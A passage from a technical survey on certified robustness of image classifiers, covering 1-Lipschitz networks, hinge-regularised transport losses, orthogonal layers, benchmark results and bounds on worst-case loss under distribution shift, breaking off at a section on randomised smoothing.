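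When the optimal plan moves a point from one class to the other, the maximiser $f$ falls by exactly the distance travelled, which is the most the constraint allows. If we classify by the sign of $f$, then $|f(x)|$ is a certified radius, as shown below. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the maximiser has the highest average radius of any 1-Lipschitz function, when the radius of a misclassified input counts as negative.

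A maximiser can still be a poor classifier, because the formula depends on the difference between average scores, not on which side of zero each score is on. Adding a constant to $f$ leaves the formula's value unchanged, so the formula doesn't determine a threshold, and sometimes no threshold works well. Béthune and colleagues prove this with points on a line. In their example, $P$ has points at 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, and $Q$ has points at 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 79. The optimal plan moves every point of $P$ three units to the right, so every maximiser must fall by 3 on each of these stretches. Between them, it can rise by at most 1. The scores therefore fall by at least 2 from one pair to the next, and a threshold that suits the pairs on the left fails on the right. The best threshold classifies at most 22 of the 40 points correctly. (Béthune and colleagues put the limit at 21, but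 a maximiser that rises by the full 1 in each gap gets 22.) A 1-Lipschitz function that zigzags between $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ classifies all 40 correctly.

### Adding a hinge

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, saw the same failure on the "two moons", a toy problem with two interlocking crescents. The classes are easy to separate, but their scores overlapped. Their remedy is the hinge-regularised loss. With $y=1$ for inputs from $P$ and $y=-1$ for inputs from $Q$, it is

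$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathbb{E}_P[f] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms are the Kantorovich-Rubinstein difference with its sign reversed, so minimising them pushes the average scores apart. The last term is the hinge, which is zero when an input's score is on the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m$ and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

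The margin $m$ is in effect the radius required of every input, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a shortfall. With $\alpha=0$ only the transport terms remain. As $\alpha$ grows, the loss approaches a pure hinge loss, which ignores every input beyond the margin. A very large $m$ makes the hinge behave like the transport terms, because when no input reaches the margin and the classes are equally common, the average hinge is $m$ minus half the difference between the two classes' average scores.

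On the 40 points, the hinge can change which function has the lowest loss. With $m=\tfrac12$, every maximiser of the transport terms has a loss of at least $-3+4.5\alpha$. The zigzag function with its scores at the two end points stretched to $\pm2.5$ has a smaller difference in average scores, 1.2, but no hinge penalty, so its loss is $-1.2$. This is lower than the loss of every maximiser when $\alpha>0.4$, and no 1-Lipschitz function has a lower loss when $\alpha\ge2$.

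Serrurier and colleagues prove that the new loss still corresponds to a transport problem. The plan can now give some points extra weight, up to a limit set by $\alpha$, and so includes more of the close pairs, which are the hardest to classify. On the 40 points, the best function makes no errors when the hinge has a large weight, but it does make errors when the weight is small. This contradicts their claim that, for equally common classes with a wide enough gap, the best function makes no errors at any hinge weight. They used $\alpha=50$ in their experiments.

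### Building the constraint into the layers

All of this requires a network that is 1-Lipschitz throughout training. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is enough to keep each layer's constant at or below 1. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by an estimate of this norm. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early leaves the layer's constant slightly above 1. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of 20 layers, the product of the constants is about 1.5, and the computed radii may be 50% too large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues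 (2026) instead recommend Gram iteration, which bounds the norm from above.

Normalising by the largest stretch leaves the other directions free to shrink. A direction that ten successive layers halve keeps only a thousandth of its signal, and the network ends up much flatter than the constraint allows. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it preserves the length of every vector. Serrurier and colleagues approach orthogonality by repeating the Björck step

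$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\big)$$

Each step turns a stretch factor $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

Convolutions are harder to constrain because they apply the same weights at many overlapping positions in an image. Serrurier and colleagues correct for the overlap with a factor based on the average number of times the layer uses each pixel. They acknowledge that this isn't a strict upper bound, so the radii of their convolutional networks are close estimates rather than proven values. Béthune and colleagues used only convolutions with a provable bound. When they checked another published method meant to give orthogonal convolutions, they found Lipschitz constants above 1.

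Newer designs make orthogonality automatic. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$, so ordinary gradient descent on $\theta$ never breaks the constraint. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, collects many such layers with a common interface.

The ReLU activation is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards negative signals and their gradients. Béthune and colleagues cite a proof that a ReLU network which preserves gradient length everywhere can only be an affine function. The usual replacement is a sorting activation such as GroupSort2, also called MaxMin, which puts each pair of numbers in ascending order, so $(3,-1)$ becomes $(-1,3)$. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the signal and of the gradient. It can also build functions with a kink, such as $|x|$. An orthogonal layer turns $x$ into $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$,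 sorting gives $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and subtracting the first entry from the second and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $|x|$. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes that the product bound is tight for networks with orthogonal layers and this activation. For ordinary networks, the bound is usually far too high.

Transformers don't fit this scheme. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope has no upper limit. Some modified attention layers do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

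### From scores to radii

With two classes and a single score $f$, the network predicts the class from the sign of $f(x)$. A change $\delta$ to the input changes the score by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, and the sign can't flip unless the score changes by at least $|f(x)|$, so $|f(x)|$ is a certified radius.

With several classes, suppose the whole vector of scores $F$ is 1-Lipschitz:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

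Let $a$ be the predicted class and $b$ any other. The gap $F_a-F_b$ is the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has 1 in position $a$, $-1$ in position $b$ and zeros elsewhere. The length of that vector is $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2$. The prediction therefore cannot change within

$$r(x) = \frac{F_a(x)-\max_{b\ne a}F_b(x)}{\sqrt2}$$

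If the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.4, the radius is $0.7/\sqrt2\approx0.49$. If the network's constant is $L$ instead of 1, the radius is divided by $L$.

Serrurier and colleagues use a weaker constraint, under which each score is 1-Lipschitz separately. The highest score can then fall by $\|\delta\|_2$ while the second-highest rises by the same amount, so the radius is only half the gap, here 0.35. The joint constraint prevents this because the sum of the squared changes in all scores can't exceed $\|\delta\|_2^2$. But it also tends to make the gaps smaller, so neither constraint always gives larger radii.

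Certified accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Each radius applies to a single input; a later section derives a distributional guarantee from these radii.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a study that formally verified a certification program and found exploitable errors in the reference code of an earlier method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

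### The first experiments with the transport loss

Serrurier and colleagues tested their loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where the task was to detect glasses in celebrity portraits. The table shows accuracy on CelebA under two attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 and 5. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The last three networks have orthogonal layers and sorting activations.

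| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 2 | PGD, 5 | Carlini-Wagner, 2 | Carlini-Wagner, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 98.0% | 82.0% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 94.5% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| Hinge only | 97.2% | 88.7% | 34.9% | 80.8% | 29.5% |
| Hinge-regularised transport | 96.1% | 88.8% | 69.8% | 88.6% | 56.4% |

The transport loss clearly helped at the larger budget. It also beat the plain hinge loss set to the same margin on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The altered portraits were easier to interpret, because the attacks had to draw something like glasses around the eyes or erase existing glasses. The changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were barely visible.

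These are again upper limits on robust accuracy, and each comes from only 500 test images. A classifier that always answers "no glasses" would have a higher robust accuracy than 56.4%, because about 62% of the people in the test set wear no glasses and no attack can change its answer.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent networks keep the Lipschitz constraint but drop the transport loss. BRONet, introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. Its loss puts less weight on images that already have a large margin, so training focuses on the rest.

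Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. They update each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal matrix, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They replace convolutions with layers that shift some channels by one pixel, which preserves length exactly. The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. They train with the EMMA loss, a form of cross-entropy that requires the correct class to outscore the runner-up by a large margin.

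The next table gives the certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_2$ radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The table also includes AOL, a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal layers, for comparison. AOL uses cross-entropy with a margin, so no network in the table uses a transport loss.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
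|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Adding generated training images helped more than changing the network. Without these images, the larger LipNeXt was better on unaltered images but worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If this continued, each further gain of that size would take twice as much additional data as the last.

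ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. That is only half a point above the 40.7% of BRONet, which had 86 million parameters but, unlike LipNeXt, used extra generated images. The gain is larger at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt reached 22.4% and an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters reached 14.2%.

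Making networks larger still seems to help. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping sooner, with certified accuracy of 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128. However, Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

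Hu and colleagues did not test the transport loss on the same networks, so none of these results shows that it is worse. Béthune and colleagues report one small comparison, in which they trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. Both networks learned almost all the training labels. At a radius of 36/255, robust accuracy on those training images was 91% with the hinge-regularised transport loss and 38% with cross-entropy. But they tested only one setting of each loss, and the settings can greatly affect the results.

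### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argue, against a common objection, that a network with such a gentle slope can still represent a complicated boundary between classes, because the constraint limits the slope of the scores and not the boundary. If an ordinary network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $g/L$ is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, since dividing all scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The random labels support this, because they follow no simple rule and the constrained network still reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images.

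They blame the loss for the poor accuracy often reported. An ordinary network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by making its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the loss keeps pulling on inputs that it already classifies correctly. The remedy is to multiply the scores by a number $\tau$, which they call the temperature, before computing the loss. For two classes, the loss becomes

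$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,y f(x) \quad\text{for small }\tau$$

With a small $\tau$, minimising cross-entropy is nearly the same as maximising the Kantorovich-Rubinstein difference, so it produces the large radii and weak classification of a transport loss. With a large $\tau$, inputs close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it dominate the loss, and training favours accuracy.

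They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\tau$:

| $\tau$ | Unaltered | Certified, 0.14 | PGD, 0.14 | Certified, 0.42 | PGD, 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 43.4% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
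| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

With $\tau=1$, the default in most software, this network is about 12 points less accurate than with $\tau=8$. Certified accuracy is highest at $\tau=2$ for the small radius and at $\tau=0.5$ for the large one. Lowering $\tau$ also brings certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under PGD, probably because the network's slope is then closer to its upper limit. With better-tuned losses, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

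The reply settles what these networks can represent, but training still involves a tradeoff between accuracy and radius. The function $g/L$ is as accurate as $g$, but its score gaps are tiny, and so are its radii. On hard data, training for a larger radius lowers accuracy considerably. When Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255, its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 57.0% to 41.0%.

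## Bounding the worst-case loss from a trained network's slope

Most existing networks were trained without a limit on their slope, and rebuilding a large one from 1-Lipschitz layers may be impractical. We can still bound the worst-case loss of such a network using how steeply its loss rises as the input changes. Researchers use three quantities for this. Two of them, the Lipschitz bound and the concave certificate, are proved upper bounds. The third, the gradient estimate, averages the slope at the data points. It approximates the worst-case loss for small budgets but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

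### The Lipschitz bound

This is the simple certificate from the beginning, which adds $L\varepsilon$ to the original average loss. For any $Q$ in the Wasserstein ball around $P$, with $\pi$ the cheapest coupling of the two, the argument in symbols is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big] \le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(x,x')\big]$$
$$\le L\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x,x')^p]\big)^{1/p} \le L\varepsilon$$

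The bound holds for any network, provided that $L$ is valid everywhere the data could be moved. With $p=\infty$ we only need the slope within $\varepsilon$ of the data, but with a finite $p$ a small share of the probability can move much farther, so a slope measured near the data is not enough.

Even the exact $L$ can give a loose bound. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example. The loss is $|x|$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12$ outside, and the only data point is at $2$. The steepest slope is $1$, so the bound on the increase is $\varepsilon$. But the slope is $1$ only near the origin, where the loss is low, so the adversary moves the point right, where the slope is $\tfrac12$. The true increase under $W_1$ is therefore $\varepsilon/2$.

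### Layer-by-layer estimates

The estimate of $L$ that takes the least computation is again the product of the layers' spectral norms, multiplied by $\sqrt2$ for the cross-entropy loss because the gradient of that loss with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt2$.

The product of the layers' norms usually far overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, because it is computed as if each layer's output pointed in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Take a layer that doubles one coordinate and halves another, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged (ignoring activations), so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

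The product also ignores which ReLU units are on at the same time. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,\,b-x)$$

Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the estimate, which is the product of the norms, is 2 whatever the bias $b$. With $b=0.1$, both units are on between 0 and 0.1, and the slope there is 2. With $b=-0.1$, they are never on together and the slope is never more than 1, so the estimate is too large.

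### A tighter bound for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear on each region of input space where the same units are on. Write $D_h$ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer $h$ that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. On that region the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every input feature, is

$$J_D = W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1$$

The early 2026 version of the paper by Le and colleagues bounds the worst-case loss with the largest of these Jacobians. For Euclidean distance and cross-entropy, the constant is

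$$L = \sqrt2\,\max_D\|J_D\|_2$$

where the maximum is over the on-off patterns that actually occur for some input. This removes both sources of looseness, because it multiplies the matrices before taking the norm and skips patterns that never occur. In the small example it gives the network's slope as 2 for $b=0.1$ and 1 for $b=-0.1$.

The proof combines the Lipschitz bound with a 2020 theorem by Jordan and Dimakis, which requires the network to be in general position. Roughly, this means the places where different units switch must not coincide by accident. With $b=0$ in the example, both units switch at 0. The network is then $f(x)=x$, but the chain rule applied with both units on gives a slope of 2 at 0. The assumption is mild because almost every choice of weights avoids such coincidences.

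The theorem also covers other norms, but its printed constant for them doesn't match the proof. When the ground cost is the $\ell_r$ norm, the proof gives a factor of $2^{1/r}$ in place of $\sqrt2$, while the theorem has $2^{1-1/r}$. For $\ell_\infty$ the printed factor is twice as large as necessary, so the bound still holds, but for $\ell_1$ it is half of what it should be, and the bound can fail. For example, with two logits $x$ and $-x$ the printed constant is 1, but the cross-entropy for the first class is $\log(1+e^{-2x})$, whose slope approaches 2 in magnitude. Le and colleagues also state the result for the DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences that AutoAttack uses, but their proof leaves out the denominator.

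The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. Suppose an input can move indefinitely in some direction without any unit switching, while a wrong logit gains on the correct one at rate $l$. The adversary takes one sample of the correct class and moves a tiny part of its weight very far in that direction. Under $W_1$ this raises the average loss by nearly $l\varepsilon$. If $l=L$ the certificate is exact, and Le and colleagues show a classifier with two inputs and eight hidden units for which the two bounds are equal. The construction needs unbounded inputs, so it does not apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

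They extend the upper bound to smooth networks by taking the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs. The lower bound they state for smooth networks is wrong, because a smooth network's slope may be steep only over a short distance. For example, with logits $\tanh(10x)$ and 0 and one data point of the first class at $x=100$, their formula has $l=10$ and gives an increase of at least $10\varepsilon$. But the loss can rise by at most 1 in total, and only if the point moves a distance of about 100, so the true increase is about $0.01\varepsilon$.

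The maximum over patterns is hard to compute in practice. A network with 100 hidden units could have as many as $2^{100}$ patterns, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Checking only the patterns at the data points is easy, but it can miss the steepest region, so the result may be too small to certify anything. Overestimating the maximum is safe, but it makes the certificate equally loose. Le and colleagues' main experiments test image classifiers against attacks, so they don't show how much the Jacobian bound would gain on networks of that size.

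### The gradient estimate

The Lipschitz bound uses the steepest slope anywhere. For a very small budget, what matters is the slope at the data points themselves. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proved that for $1<p<\infty$ and $1/p+1/q=1$,

$$\sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^q\big)^{1/q} + o(\varepsilon)$$

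The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures movement. If movement is measured in Euclidean distance, the dual is also Euclidean, and if it is measured in $\ell_\infty$, the dual is the sum of absolute values. The term $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires the loss to have a continuous gradient that grows no faster than $\|x\|^{p-1}$.

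The formula comes from moving each data point $x$ by a small vector $v(x)$. The loss rises by about $\langle\nabla\ell(x),v(x)\rangle$, which is at most $\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*\,\|v(x)\|$. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of this product by the gradient term times $(\mathbb{E}\|v\|^p)^{1/p}$, and the budget limits the second factor to $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, the adversary reaches the bound by moving each point in proportion to the size of its gradient. For example, if two data points have gradients of length 1 and 7, the gradient term is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$. The adversary moves the points by $0.2\varepsilon$ and $1.4\varepsilon$, and the average loss rises by about $5\varepsilon$. A pointwise adversary, which can move each point by at most $\varepsilon$, raises the average loss by only about $4\varepsilon$.

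Bartl and colleagues propose the gradient term as a simple measure of a network's robustness, since computing it takes only one gradient per data point for any architecture. They also prove that if the weights already minimise the ordinary loss, choosing new weights to minimise the worst-case loss brings no improvement of order $\varepsilon$. For a small budget, the term therefore applies to both the existing network and the best robustly trained network of the same kind.

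### Why the estimate is not a certificate

The formula drops the error term, which can have either sign. In the earlier example with loss $z^2/2$ and data points at 0 and 3, the gradient term under $W_2$ is $\sqrt{9/2}\approx2.12$, and the exact worst-case loss works out to

$$2.25 + 2.12\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2$$

The estimate keeps only the first two terms, so it is too low at every positive budget. At $\varepsilon^2=2$ it gives 5.25, while the true worst case is 6.25. When the loss flattens out away from the data, the estimate can be too high.

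A bound on the curvature turns the estimate into a certificate. Let $L_{xx}$ again be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. A move from $x$ to $x'$ then raises the loss by at most

$$\langle\nabla\ell(x),x'-x\rangle + \tfrac12L_{xx}\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

Averaging this over a coupling bounds the total increase under $W_2$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2\big)^{1/2} + \tfrac12L_{xx}\varepsilon^2$$

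In the example, $L_{xx}=1$, so this bound is exact. For deep networks, it has the same problem as the penalty method. For the earlier six ELU layers, the bound on $L_{xx}$ was 15,500, so at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the correction alone is over 1,900.

### Training with the gradient estimate

The estimate is still useful for training, because the adversary can use it to divide its budget between images. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune classifiers already robust to pointwise attacks. The aim was to add robustness to an adversary with $p=2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance at the usual budget of 8/255.

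Their training loss comes from TRADES, a standard method of adversarial training. It adds the cross-entropy on the original image to six times a term that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the altered image. In place of the pointwise attack, each image takes 20 steps of the form

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\varepsilon}{20}\,\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell), \qquad \Upsilon = \big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1^2\big)^{1/2}$$

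After each step, a projection returns the data to the Wasserstein ball. The loss in this formula and its gradient are both zero on images the network already misclassifies, so the adversary doesn't use its budget on them.

$\Upsilon$ depends on the whole training set and changes with every update of the weights. Bai and colleagues estimate it for each batch from a random tenth of the training images. They give the batch a budget of $\varepsilon\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity for the batch alone. Batches with steep gradients get more than $\varepsilon$, and those with shallow gradients get less. If the weights stayed fixed and $\Upsilon$ were exact, the squared budgets would average $\varepsilon^2$, as the Wasserstein ball requires.

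Five CIFAR-10 networks were fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 of the original images. Fine-tuning either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the best setting of each network.

| What the network first trained on | Unaltered | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
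|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, TRADES | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Original images, filtered | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million generated images, 200 epochs | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

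Every network became more accurate under the distributional attack, which is impressive for so little extra training, but less accurate on unaltered images. The three that had started with extra data also lost some pointwise robustness, perhaps because fine-tuning used only the original images. Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch against both adversaries to avoid this, but did not try it because of the computation required.

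The results depended heavily on the training settings. With a high learning rate on all layers, the fourth network's accuracy under the distributional attack fell from 53.2% to below 20%. The attack used to measure distributional robustness was also nearly the same as the one used in training, so some of the gain may be specific to that attack.

### The concave certificate

The Lipschitz bound assumes that the loss can keep rising at its steepest rate, and the gradient estimate assumes that it keeps rising at its initial rate. Chu instead records how much the loss can rise at each distance. For a data point $x_i$, the growth function is

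$$\Delta_i(t) = \sup\big\{\ell(x')-\ell(x_i) : d(x_i,x')\le t\big\}$$

Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest of these over the sample. The least concave majorant of $\Delta$, written $C$, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $\Delta$. It looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of $\Delta$. For $p=1$, the concave certificate bounds the rise in average loss by $C(\varepsilon)$.

The proof is short. Take any $Q$ with $W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ and the cheapest coupling $\pi$. Each move raises the loss by at most $\Delta(d(x,x'))$, which is at most $C(d(x,x'))$. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

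$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(d(x,x'))\big] \le C\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x,x')]\big) \le C(\varepsilon)$$

The last step holds because $C$ never decreases. For a larger finite $p$, the same proof works if we treat the growth as a function of $d^p$ and evaluate the majorant at $\varepsilon^p$. The loss needn't be differentiable or have a Lipschitz constant. Chu also shows that for a finite $p$ the certificate is either finite at every budget or infinite at every budget.

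To compare the three quantities, take the loss $\min(z^2,1)$ with a single data point at 0, $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. The steepest slope is 2, just before $z=1$, so the Lipschitz bound on the increase is 0.5. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the gradient estimate is also zero. The growth function is $\min(t^2,1)$. The smallest concave function above it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at $t=1$ and is flat after that, so $C(0.25)=0.25$. An adversary can achieve this increase by moving a quarter of the probability to $z=1$, so the concave certificate is exact.

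| Increase in loss at $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Concave certificate | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| True value | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

For $p=2$ the true increase is $\varepsilon^2$, so the gradient estimate is right to first order, as the theorem of Bartl and colleagues implies. For $p=1$, which the theorem excludes, the true increase is $\varepsilon$, so the estimate of zero is wrong however small the budget. Even a tiny budget can then move some probability far enough to reach a part of the loss that the gradient at the data point does not reflect.

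With more than one data point the certificate can be loose, because it treats every point as the most vulnerable one. Adding a second data point at $z=2$, where the loss is already 1 and cannot rise, leaves the growth function $\Delta$ unchanged. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ the certificate is still exact, since the adversary can use the whole budget on the point at 0. At $\varepsilon=0.75$ the certificate allows an increase of 0.75, but the average loss can rise only from 0.5 to 1.

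The dual formula shows the same thing in general. Since a concave curve is the lower edge of the lines above it, the certificate for $p=1$ equals

$$C(\varepsilon) = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \max_i\,\sup_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x_i)-\lambda\,d(x_i,x')\big]\Big\}$$

The exact increase has an average over the data points where this formula has a maximum.

### A score for each layer

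Finding the growth function of a deep network is no easier than finding the worst-case change. Chu therefore replaces it with an upper bound, called an adversarial score, that can be built layer by layer. An adversarial score of a function $f$ is any concave, non-decreasing function $F$ such that moving the input by $t$ from any starting point moves the output by at most $F(t)$. If $A$ is an adversarial score of the whole loss, the average loss rises by at most $A(\varepsilon)$ for every $p$.

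Scores combine easily. If layer $h$ has score $F_h$ and the next layer $g$ has score $F_g$, a move of $t$ in the input moves the output of $h$ by at most $F_h(t)$ and the output of $g$ by at most $F_g(F_h(t))$. A linear layer has the score $\|W\|t$. For $n$ tanh units and Euclidean distance, the score is

$$F(t) = 2\sqrt n\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{t}{2\sqrt n}\Big)$$

It starts with slope 1 and levels off at $2\sqrt n$, because each output stays between $-1$ and 1.

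For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers of 16 tanh units and three weight matrices, each of norm 10. The Lipschitz bound on the change in output is $1000t$. At $t=0.001$, the Lipschitz bound is 1 and the score is almost exactly 1. At $t=0.1$, the bound is 100 and the score is 68. At $t=1$, the bound is 1,000 and the score is 80. The score never exceeds 80.

This helps at large distances, but it does not fix the weakness of layer-by-layer estimates. For small $t$, the score of this network is the product of the norms. The scores of ReLU and cross-entropy are straight lines, so for an ordinary ReLU classifier the score equals the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound at every distance, and the Jacobian bound is the better tool.

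The score is also less precise than the concave certificate because it covers every starting point, not only the data. For the loss $\min(z^2,1)$, the score is $2t-t^2$ up to $t=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ this gives 0.4375, which is the rise from $z=0.75$ to $z=1$, even though the only data point is at 0.

The method covers some parts whose Lipschitz constant is infinite or huge. The square root of the absolute error has an infinite slope at zero, but its score is $\sqrt t$. The normalisation step inside LayerNorm, a standard part of transformers, divides a vector by its typical size plus a small constant for stability. Its slope can be very large for tiny vectors, but its score levels off at $2\sqrt n$ for a vector of length $n$. For attention layers, the method must also assume a limit on the size of the inputs.

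Chu tested the score on a regression task. A neural network with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units predicted the shortest travel time to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 random points on the city's road network. The loss was the absolute error. The ground cost was the Euclidean distance between locations plus 0.0001 times the change in travel time, so the adversary could also alter the labels.

As the training loss fell, all three quantities at $\varepsilon=0.001$ rose, so the network became more sensitive. The score was well below the Lipschitz bound and fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. Chu then varied the budget from 0 to 0.001 at the points in training with the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss. The score stayed below the Lipschitz bound and flattened as the budget grew, as expected from tanh units. But the experiment did not compute the true worst-case loss or a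 lower bound on it, so it is unclear how much slack remains. The network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, is also far smaller than the image classifiers that most of these certificates are meant for.

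## Certificates from adding random noise

Lipschitz bounds for ordinary networks are loose because nobody can compute exactly how steep a large network is. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, which adds random noise to the input before passing it to the network and averages the outputs over the noise. Averaging flattens the steep parts, and the noise level alone limits how steep the result can be.

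### A vote among noisy copies

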